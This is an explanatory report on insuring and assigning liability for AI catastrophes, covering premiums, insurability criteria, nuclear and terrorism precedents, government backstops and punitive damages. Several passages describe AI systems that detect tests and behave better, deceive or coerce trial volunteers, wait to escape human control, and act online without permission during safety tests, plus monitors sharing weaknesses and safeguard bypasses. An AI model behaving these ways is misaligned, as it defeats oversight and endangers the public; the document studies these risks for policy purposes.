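|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.01 billion | $8.01 billion | $0.81 billion |
| 0.1% | $0.1 billion | $8.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 1% | $1 billion | $9 billion | $1.8 billion |

Experts can disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe without making cover impossible to sell. A hundredfold increase in the estimated probability raises the premium by only 12% when the insurers hold all the capital, and slightly more than doubles it when they hold a tenth of it.

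The same arithmetic suggests that premiums would do little to reward safety. On a $2 billion policy backed by $2 billion of capital, the premium would be between 8.01% and 9% of the policy limit. Insurers quoted Trout 6% to 10%, which is consistent with both the lowest and the highest expert estimates of the risk, so the quotes are weak evidence of how likely insurers think a catastrophe is. A precaution that halved the risk would reduce the fair premium by $10 million a year at the highest probability and by $100,000 at the lowest. An insurer would charge a careful developer 6% and a careless one 10%, a difference of $80 million, only if it believed the careless one was 4 percentage points a year more likely to cause a full loss.

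### Berliner's nine criteria

Insurers have a standard checklist for deciding whether they can cover a new kind of risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published it in 1982. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), written for the Geneva Association, the industry's think tank, applies it to generative AI.

| Criterion | What insurers want | How generative AI compares |
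|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance, in a predictable pattern | Hard to judge when nobody has systematically checked a system's output |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive it | One failure could disrupt services across an industry |
| Average loss | Moderate | Fines and damage to reputation can be very large |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to learn from | Little data now, probably enough in the medium term |
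| Information asymmetry | The client knows little that the insurer does not | Insurers struggle to check how clients manage their systems |
| Adequate premiums | High enough to cover losses, and still affordable | Uncertainty raises prices, which hurts small firms |
| Acceptable coverage limits | High enough to be useful to clients | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | Harmful or biased content raises ethical problems |
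| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover | Copyright and liability law are still changing |

In a CSIS paper, Jia and colleagues give their worst score, a violation of traditional insurability, to maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. They rate five other criteria as milder problems and one as hardly a problem. The paper's opening summary wrongly lists loss frequency instead of average loss among the violations. Jia and colleagues compare the C$812 that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement to illustrate the problem with average loss.

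Jia and colleagues call the scoring subjective, and they were assessing the risks to businesses that use generative AI. A catastrophe would score worse on loss frequency, because insurers can expect to learn from a growing number of chatbot errors but could get similar data on catastrophes only if many occurred. Risks that fail part of the checklist can still be insured. A reactor meltdown is also rare and potentially ruinous, and the American pool insures it by limiting each policy to $500 million and sending engineers to inspect the plants. The policy limit caps the insurer's loss, but victims still bear any losses above it.

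### Prices without a loss record

Trout examines how insurers priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. He concludes that they do fairly well with dangers they have identified, even when the odds are uncertain, but very badly with dangers they have not thought of.

Life insurers came through Covid-19 fairly well because they already modeled epidemics and European solvency rules made them hold capital against them. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns. Some thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts disagreed. Trout counts the ransomware losses of 2020 as another effect of the pandemic that insurers failed to foresee.

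Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, even though earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacks that month cost insurers $32.5 billion. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. The danger to the airport had surely not grown that much, so at least one of the two prices, before or after the attacks, was a very poor guide to the risk.

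Cyber insurance looks better on this measure. Trout points out that in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world and cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, without causing large price rises. Still, policy limits and exclusions protected insurers from much of the possible loss, and insurers had a poor record of judging individual clients even though their prices were good on average.

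Nuclear power is Trout's best example. He cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers were assuming one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The government's Rasmussen Report of 1975 had estimated one in 20,000. According to Trout, a 1992 analysis of actual incidents showed that the insurers had been more accurate.

The comparison probably makes the insurers look more accurate than they were. At one accident in 400 reactor-years, today's 95 American reactors would suffer one about every four years, yet none has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979. Premiums also cover expenses and capital, so they can't be converted directly into probabilities. The pool now charges an average of $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover at a single-reactor site. By the same reading, that would imply a full payout about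 once every 450 years at each site, but the pool has never made one anywhere. The insurers charged enough to stay solvent for decades, but their premiums included a generous margin, so their solvency doesn't show that they forecast accidents accurately.

Nuclear premiums track safety to some extent. The pool gives each plant an engineering rating, which can add a surcharge, and Trout reports that these ratings tend to agree with the judgments of the NRC and of INPO, the power companies' own safety body. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the difference in premiums between plants at up to about 40%, which is still a small sum for a nuclear plant. The nuclear record suggests that insurers can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones but don't charge them very different prices.

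### Adding up the ways a reactor can fail

The Rasmussen Report could not estimate the risk of a meltdown by counting past ones, so it broke a meltdown into steps and estimated the probability of each. In this method, now called probabilistic risk assessment, engineers start with an initial failure, such as a power cut, and trace what has to fail next for the reactor's core to melt.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses outside power once in 20 years. It has two diesel generators, and each fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 2,500. Suppose the crew then fails to restore power in time on one occasion in ten. Multiplying these gives

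1/20 × 1/2,500 × 1/10 = 1 in 500,000 a year.

The analysts repeat this for every sequence they can think of and add up the results. The method works well for parts such as pumps and generators, because engineers have tested thousands of them. It is less reliable when parts fail together. If a flood or shared fault makes the second generator fail one time in five when the first has failed, the chance of this sequence rises to 1 in 50,000. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled most of the backup generators at once.

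An analyst could draw a similar diagram for AI, in which a criminal tries to use a model to design a weapon, the model's safeguards fail to stop the request, the developer's monitors miss it, and the criminal builds the weapon. The diagram would show where another safeguard might help most. But nobody has a test record for these steps like the one engineers have for diesel generators. The safeguards may also fail together, particularly if the developer uses one AI model to monitor another that shares its weaknesses.

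### How space-launch licences set the amount

Under American space-launch rules, the Federal Aviation Administration uses probability to set how much cover a company needs, but leaves the price to the market. Before a launch, it calculates the "maximum probable loss". Its analysts model how the rocket might fail, where the debris would fall and what it would hit. They disregard outcomes with a probability below 1 in 10 million for harm to the public, or below 1 in 100,000 for damage to government property. The company must insure against the largest remaining loss in each category or otherwise show it can pay.

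The law also caps the required cover at $500 million for claims by the public and $100 million for government property, or less if the world's insurers don't offer that much at a reasonable price. The government may pay claims above the required cover, up to a further limit, if Congress provides the money.

This method would avoid much of the argument about AI probabilities. In the $100 billion example, even the lowest of the three experts' estimates, 1 in 10,000, is a thousand times higher than the launch cut-off of 1 in 10 million for harm to the public. The developer would therefore need at least $100 billion of cover whichever expert was right. The experts would argue instead about whether the chance of a $1 trillion disaster was above the cut-off, which may be an even harder question. Rocket analysts can answer the equivalent question because physics limits how far debris can travel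 and maps show who lives underneath. With a $500 million ceiling like the one for launches, the calculation would hardly matter, since any serious estimate of the loss would exceed it.

### Asking insurers to cost disasters that have not happened

Each year since 2016, the US Treasury has given insurers a detailed scenario of an imaginary terrorist attack and asked them to calculate how much they would have to pay and how much the government's terrorism insurance program would cover. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. The instructions give the coordinates of the crash and assume that the cloud service returns within 168 hours. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose the same kind of exercise for AI disasters.

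Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% of those required to respond do so. An estimated 700 companies took part in 2017, while 57 joined a voluntary exercise run by Lloyd's of London in 2023. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants caused more than $240 billion in losses. The terrorism program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so Carpenter and colleagues think an AI version would be cheap. They expect it to train insurers and officials to think about unfamiliar disasters, and to identify precautions people could take now.

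Those benefits seem likely, but the exercise would supply only one of the two estimates a premium needs. The insurers estimate the cost of an attack that the Treasury tells them to assume, but not its probability. Even if everyone agreed that an AI disaster would cost $100 billion, the expected loss used to set the premium could range from $10 million to $1 billion a year, for annual probabilities from 0.01% to 1%. Carpenter and colleagues also argue that underwriters would temper exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters, but the exercise would have this effect only if the Treasury also asked them how plausible the disasters were.

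*Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a fuller version that includes this step. One group writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and underwriters then estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do. The paper recommends keeping the two groups independent and working on several kinds of risk at once. It argues that current analysis is weak mainly because nobody has listed enough possible disasters, which fits Trout's finding that insurers fail worst when they have not thought of a danger. The method may produce a better list, but the probabilities would still be the underwriters' opinions.

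An AI exercise would also have to deal with exclusions. Insurers calculate what they would owe under the policies they have sold, so if most of those policies exclude AI, many could truthfully answer that an enormous disaster would cost them almost nothing. The Treasury could solve this by telling them to ignore the exclusions.

Other recent attempts to put figures on an AI catastrophe are rougher. Trout and colleagues suggest that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce American output by several trillion dollars over five years if frightened businesses stopped using AI and insurers withdrew. They base this on studies of cyber disasters and give no probability. The catastrophe-bond proposal described earlier assumes an expected loss of 2% a year, but only to show how the bonds would work.

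### Why AI may be harder than reactors

A reactor design stays much the same for decades, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, the tasks would become eight times as long over a one-year policy. Insurers usually begin with small policies and expand as they learn about the risk from claims, but claims for AI would involve systems that clients no longer used.

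One proposal is to price the risk using tests instead of past insurance claims. Evaluations under normal conditions would show how often a system fails, and deliberate attacks on it, known as red teaming, would show how badly. The insurer would multiply the estimated frequency and cost of failures by how much the client uses AI, then adjust the result for the system's safeguards, the client's industry and the chance that many clients suffer losses together. Testing covers the client's current system and can reveal differences between two products built on the same model.

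Testing could work well for ordinary errors, but rare disasters are much harder to test for. If an evaluator runs a system 1,000 times without a serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would take about 3 million runs without a serious failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

Tests may not resemble real use closely enough for an insurer to price the risk from them, because an AI system may recognize a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers had programmed the cars to cheat, whereas an AI system might learn to do so without anyone intending it. If a system behaves better only when tested, more tests of the same kind would make the insurer more confident without making its estimate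 of the risk more accurate. The insurer would need other evidence, such as records from real use or methods for examining the model's internal workings.

Deliberate misuse differs from a generator failure because criminals can keep trying until they succeed. If a safeguard stops 999 out of 1,000 attempts to misuse a model, a criminal who makes 1,000 different attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Criminals also share what works and move to whichever model has the weakest protection. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse.

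### When one fault hits every client

Insurance is cheap when clients' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI error. Claims average $10 million a year. If the businesses use unrelated systems, claims will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500, so $20 million of capital is nearly always enough. If capital costs 8% a year, holding that much costs $1.6 million, and each client pays about $11,600 a year to cover average claims and the cost of capital.

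If all 1,000 businesses use the same model and a single fault would hit them all, claims still average $10 million a year, but the insurer now pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. It needs $1 billion of capital, which costs $80 million a year, so each client must pay $90,000. The premium is almost eight times as high, even though no client is more likely to suffer a loss.

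Real clients fall between these extremes. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business AI systems. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They consider this reliance on a few suppliers the one truly new problem for insurers, since most of the other threats resemble risks that insurers already know. Trout and colleagues note that each supplier offers several models with different weaknesses, and that most companies building AI products keep a rival's model ready as a backup. A backup helps if a model stops working, but it helps much less if the model has been giving subtly wrong advice for months before anyone notices.

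An insurer that covers only a few frontier developers may still have to pay out on several policies at once, because techniques for getting around one company's safeguards sometimes work on its rivals' models too. Like investors in catastrophe bonds, the insurer might also lose money on technology shares in the same disaster.

### What a crude price could still reward

An insurer can know that some precautions make a disaster less likely without knowing how likely the disaster is. Property insurers charge less for a building with sprinklers, even though they can't predict when it will burn down. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to give similar discounts for specific safeguards. For example, some defenses against prompt injection separate a system's instructions from the material it reads, so that hidden commands cannot take control. Others only look for suspicious text, which a clever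 attacker can disguise. An underwriter can tell which kind a client has installed and charge accordingly.

Cyber insurers already give discounts of up to 25% for good security. On an AI policy with a $2 billion limit and a yearly premium of 8% of that limit, a 25% discount would save the developer $40 million a year, enough to pay for a good deal of monitoring or protection against theft. But a competitive insurer might not offer it, because most of the premium pays for capital that the insurer must hold no matter how careful the developer is. The insurer would lose money on the discount unless the safeguards cut the yearly chance of a full payout by at least 2 percentage points. A mutual could give larger discounts and recover the money from its less careful members, and a legislature could require other insurers to do the same.

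Crude pricing also favors precautions that the insurer can observe. A developer could earn a discount by installing a recognized safeguard, and pay for that safeguard by cutting research into dangers that no one yet knows how to measure. AI insurers have no indicator of risk as reliable as the age and material of Michigan's fuel tanks. The precautions that are easiest to verify mostly concern theft, intruders and known kinds of misuse. An insurer could price those risks with some confidence, but it would have much less basis for charging one developer more than another for the risk that a highly capable system escapes its developer's control.

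## Losses larger than anyone can pay

Even if insurers agreed on the probability of an AI catastrophe, the largest losses under discussion would far exceed what any of them could pay. Human extinction would leave nobody to pay claims or receive compensation.

### Where the money runs out

Weil's figure of $16 trillion for the American cost of COVID-19 gives a sense of the scale. Trout and colleagues put the direct, health-related losses alone at more than $10 trillion. A million deaths would cost about $10 trillion at the value American regulators put on a life, which Daniel Filan gives as roughly $10 million in the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024). Courts tend to award somewhat less per death, because the law of damages mostly ignores what a life was worth to the person who lost it.

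| Source of money | Amount | Share of a $16 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Largest specialist AI policy | $50 million | 0.0003% |
| OpenAI's reported AI cover | $300 million | 0.002% |
| AI catastrophe bonds, at the high end of AI Frontiers' forecast | $5 billion | 0.03% |
| American nuclear scheme, all layers | $16.3 billion | 0.1% |
| Trout's limit for one company's commercial cover | $20 billion | 0.1% |
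| Yearly cap on the federal terrorism program | $100 billion | 0.6% |
| Anthropic's cash | $131 billion | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's market value in November 2026 | $1.75 trillion | 11% |

A $1 billion loss would exhaust any AI policy a developer is known to have. At $10 million a life, $20 billion of cover would pay for 2,000 deaths. Trout and colleagues, who include staff of insurers and brokers, expect a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers but not overwhelm them. Beyond that, they think governments would have to provide most of the money. Catastrophe bonds can draw on a much larger pool of investors, but they supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, partly because investors must set aside every dollar they might owe.

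The disaster could also destroy much of this money. Leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared, so even insurers that had never sold an AI policy could lose money on their investments. A government can borrow, but $16 trillion is more than half of what the United States produces in a year.

### Why extinction falls outside any payment scheme

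Weil calls some harms "practically non-compensable", meaning that victims could not sue or could not collect what a court awarded them. After a million deaths, the courts might still work, but the developer and its insurer would be bankrupt. A worse disaster could stop the courts from working. After extinction, there would be nobody to bring a claim, hear it or pay it, so a larger insurance fund would make no difference.

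The developer's staff would die too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. Weil argues that this is still far too weak, and gives the example of a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. If it is worth $50 billion, the risk of extinction costs it only $50,000 in expectation. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that comes to $80 billion. The gamble is therefore good for the company and bad for everyone else, even before counting people not yet born. (Regulators' value of a life comes from small risks to a few people, so it is a crude guide to a risk that everyone shares.)

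### Why the premium leaves out most of the harm

Suppose an insurer with $20 billion of capital covers a developer that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the insurer, like the developer, is judgment-proof, because it can lose only its $20 billion. Its expected loss is therefore $20 million a year, or 2% of the expected harm. Apart from expenses and the cost of capital, it has no reason to charge more than that.

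If the disaster instead cost $10 trillion, the expected harm would be ten times as high, but the insurer's expected loss would still be $20 million. A precaution that reduced the damage from $10 trillion to $100 billion would prevent 99% of the harm but would not reduce the insurer's payout.

### How the terrorism program works

Trout and colleagues estimate that the September 2001 attacks on the United States cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars. Deaths and property damage account for only $56 billion of that, and consumer fear probably caused most of the rest. After the attacks, many insurers excluded terrorism from their policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, which grounded flights and halted construction. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires many commercial insurers to offer terrorism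 cover and commits the government to sharing large losses.

The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives the program's current terms. The Treasury secretary must first certify that an event was terrorism. The government pays nothing until insured losses across the industry pass $200 million in a year. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of insurance the program covers. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible.

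Suppose an insurer collected $2 billion in those premiums and owes $2.4 billion after an attack. The insurer pays the first $400 million and another $400 million of the remaining $2 billion, for a total of $800 million. The government pays the other $1.6 billion.

Neither insurers nor the government owes anything under the program for insured losses above $100 billion in a year. In the $240 billion nuclear-plant scenario that Carpenter and colleagues cite, more than half of the losses would be above the cap. When losses stay below thresholds set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through a surcharge on commercial insurance premiums.

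The program already covers cyberattacks that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism, but not an accident in which an AI system escapes its developer's control. According to the Treasury Department, it expires on December 31, 2027, unless Congress renews it.

### A backstop for AI

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar program for AI but wait for better data on losses before launching it. Private insurers might pay the first $500 million or so, and an industry-funded pool would pay the next tens of billions. The government would pay only for losses above that level, so insurers and developers would still have money at stake.

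The law would have to define an AI catastrophe in advance. A reactor accident has an obvious location, while a fault in a widely used model could harm thousands of businesses at once. CSIS therefore wants the law to specify the kind of model failure, the size of the loss and the official who decides. It cites the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers over whether a war exclusion applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. They settled the $1.4 billion dispute more than six years after the attack.

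CSIS also argues that a backstop would cost nothing if no catastrophe happened. The government would spend nothing in that case, but the promise would still be valuable to developers, much as the nuclear liability cap is to reactor owners. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism program a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks why the public should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccines, may not provide a clear public good.

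Trout replies that developers already have a free government guarantee, because no government could credibly refuse to help victims or rescue a vital industry after a disaster. The government may as well charge developers for that risk beforehand. If it makes the guarantee explicit, it can also demand better security in return. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons.

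### Charging for the guarantee

Trout's 2024 proposal would require developers to buy insurance from the government before each large training run. If experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, the fair fee would be $100 million. Evidence that halved their estimate would save the developer $50 million. A commercial premium would fall by a much smaller proportion, because it mostly covers the cost of holding capital in reserve, which the government would not need to do.

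The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Suppose 30% say the risk is above 1 in 10,000, but the experts had predicted on average that only 20% would. Those who gave that answer earn a bonus because it was more common than predicted. People who hold a view tend to give higher estimates of how many others share it than people who don't, so experts have the best chance of earning the bonus if they answer honestly. This works only if most respondents expect the others to be honest.

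Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, fining collusion, and making sure most respondents are independent. The method rewards people for reporting what they believe, even if they are wrong.

He also recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. That could repeat a mistake he finds in the nuclear program, where the government based its fee on a reactor's maximum power, so running the reactor more safely didn't lower the owner's fee. Careful and careless developers would pay the same for training runs of the same size unless the survey also covered each developer's precautions.

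The fees would help pay for safety research, and the government would add the most to projects that several developers supported. Under the usual matching formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project would receive $16 million if four developers each gave $1 million, but only $4 million if a single developer gave $4 million.

Because developers would pay the fee before anything went wrong, it could include a charge for the risk of extinction. Trout acknowledges that a government is as judgment-proof as anyone else against that risk. That part of the fee would therefore be a tax on creating the risk rather than a payment for a promise of compensation.

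Weil doubts that such a tax would work well for AI. A carbon tax works because every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but two models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. He argues that if officials could judge the danger accurately before release, they might simply decide whether to allow the model.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would have courts award punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm that reveals how dangerous it was. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The court would make the developer compensate them for their injuries and pay punitive damages for the much larger disaster it had risked.

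*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also by Weil, gives a formula for each victim's share:

*S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)*

- *S* is the punitive award to the victim.
- *N* is the expected harm, judged at the time of training or release, from disasters too large for anyone to pay for.
- *C<sub>P</sub>* is the harm the victim suffered, and *C<sub>T</sub>* is the total payable harm that the system could have been expected to cause.
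- *E<sub>P</sub>* measures how closely the victim's injury is linked to the larger danger. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the danger, and lower if they reduce the danger by less.
- *E<sub>A</sub>* is the average of that measure across all the payable harms.

Suppose a system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people, which makes *N* $1 billion. It also has a 10% chance of causing a near miss that does $10 million of harm, so *C<sub>T</sub>* is $1 million. The near miss happens. Half the harm falls on patients the system deceived, with a link of 1 to the larger danger, and half on customers it billed wrongly, with a link of 0.25. The average link is therefore 0.625.

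- Patients: $1 billion × (5 / 1) × (1 / 0.625) = $8 billion
- Customers: $1 billion × (5 / 1) × (0.25 / 0.625) = $2 billion

The developer pays $10 billion in punitive damages. Before release, it had a 10% chance of having to pay this, so its expected payment was $1 billion, equal to the expected harm from the larger disaster. Weil also suggests that courts could estimate *C<sub>T</sub>* from the harm the system actually did. That would be easier, but here it would cut the total award to $1 billion. The developer would then expect to pay only $100 million, a tenth of the risk it created.

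### Obstacles in court

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that courts have never based an award on a disaster that did not happen. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation, and in the example they are 1,000 times the compensation. Weil thinks judges are unlikely to change the rules themselves. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and a clear statute might reduce the constitutional problem by giving developers fair warning.

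A jury would also have to decide how close the near miss came to disaster, with each side calling its own experts. Weil argues that juries need only be right on average, because developers respond to the damages they expect to pay. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a fixed formula based on a checklist of warning signs, which would give juries less discretion, but Weil considers the formula arbitrary. Trout expects courts' estimates to vary so much that developers might see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research.

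The plan also depends on how often a near miss gives warning before a disaster. In the table, expected catastrophic harm stays at $1 billion, as in the example, and only the chance of a near miss changes. The developer is worth $50 billion.

| Chance of a near miss | Punitive damages needed | What the developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 2% | $50 billion | $1 billion |
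| 1% | $100 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $0.05 billion |

If a developer cuts the chance of a near miss from 10% to 2% but leaves the chance of catastrophe the same, its expected punitive damages do not change, because the award for each near miss rises to compensate. The formula is supposed to stop developers from merely hiding the problem in this way. But once the award exceeds everything the developer owns, the developer cannot pay any more per near miss, so making near misses rarer does reduce what it can expect to pay.

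Weil accepts this limit in *Your AI Breaks It?*. He thinks punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, as in the first row. In the interview he put that loss at about $10 billion, which would make the limit $10 trillion. With only 10 warnings, the limit would be $100 billion. Matching the $80 quadrillion figure for extinction would take eight million warnings for every extinction.

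Incidents that could serve as warnings are common. CSIS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted on the live internet without permission in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. But none of the summer's escapes from testing did substantial harm, so there was little to claim in court. A near miss that injures nobody would produce no punitive damages, even though it may be the most useful kind of warning.

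### Do precautions against small losses prevent large ones?

Weil relies on precautions that prevent both small and large losses. Trout, more cautiously, expects work against lesser catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction to the extent that the two are correlated.

The risks of a small and a large disaster are correlated when both would begin with the same failure. For example, a thief who copied a model's weights could use them to commit fraud or to attack a power grid.

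An insurer wants the precautions that save it the most in claims. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two measures. A filter that catches billing errors would cut expected claims by $15 million a year. Better containment would cost the same and cut expected claims by $12 million a year, but it would also halve the chance of a disaster too large for the insurer to pay for. The insurer would prefer the filter because it would save $3 million more a year in claims.

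Fixing small failures could also hide a larger one. Weil warns that a system more aware of its situation than the one in the clinical trial might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Training that stopped only clumsy deception would prevent lawsuits but leave that danger in place. A developer facing fewer claims might also trust its systems with more important work, so the remaining failures would do more damage.

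Some evidence suggests that ordinary and extreme risks can move in opposite directions. Trout and colleagues report that AI models have become more accurate and better behaved on standard tests, but that their abilities are growing faster than their reliability. As a result, the worst incidents seem to be getting more serious, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Insurers would therefore need to check whether a precaution addresses the larger danger, but they have little financial reason to do so unless the law requires it.

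### The case for direct rules or a ban

Some policy researchers think financial incentives should play only a supporting role. Weil (2024) reports in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see lawsuits mainly as a "gap-filler" until the government regulates frontier AI properly. Emilia Javorsky has proposed requiring developers to get approval before going ahead, as drug makers must for new drugs. Weil prefers liability because he thinks developers know more than regulators about making their systems safe, but he accepts that approval may be necessary if disasters are likely to come without warning.

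Supporters of prohibition object to putting a price on extinction at all. A fee or damages award lets a developer take the risk if it expects to earn enough, and they believe no company has the right to make that choice for everyone else. They would forbid systems above a certain capability level, at least until someone can show how to control them.

Weil concedes that a developer could take every known precaution and still cause a disaster, and that no policy short of an outright ban would prevent this. He opposes relying on a ban because he thinks it would be extraordinarily difficult to enforce worldwide. Supporters of a ban see that difficulty as a reason to start building the means of enforcement now, since nobody would be left after an extinction to hold the developer responsible.
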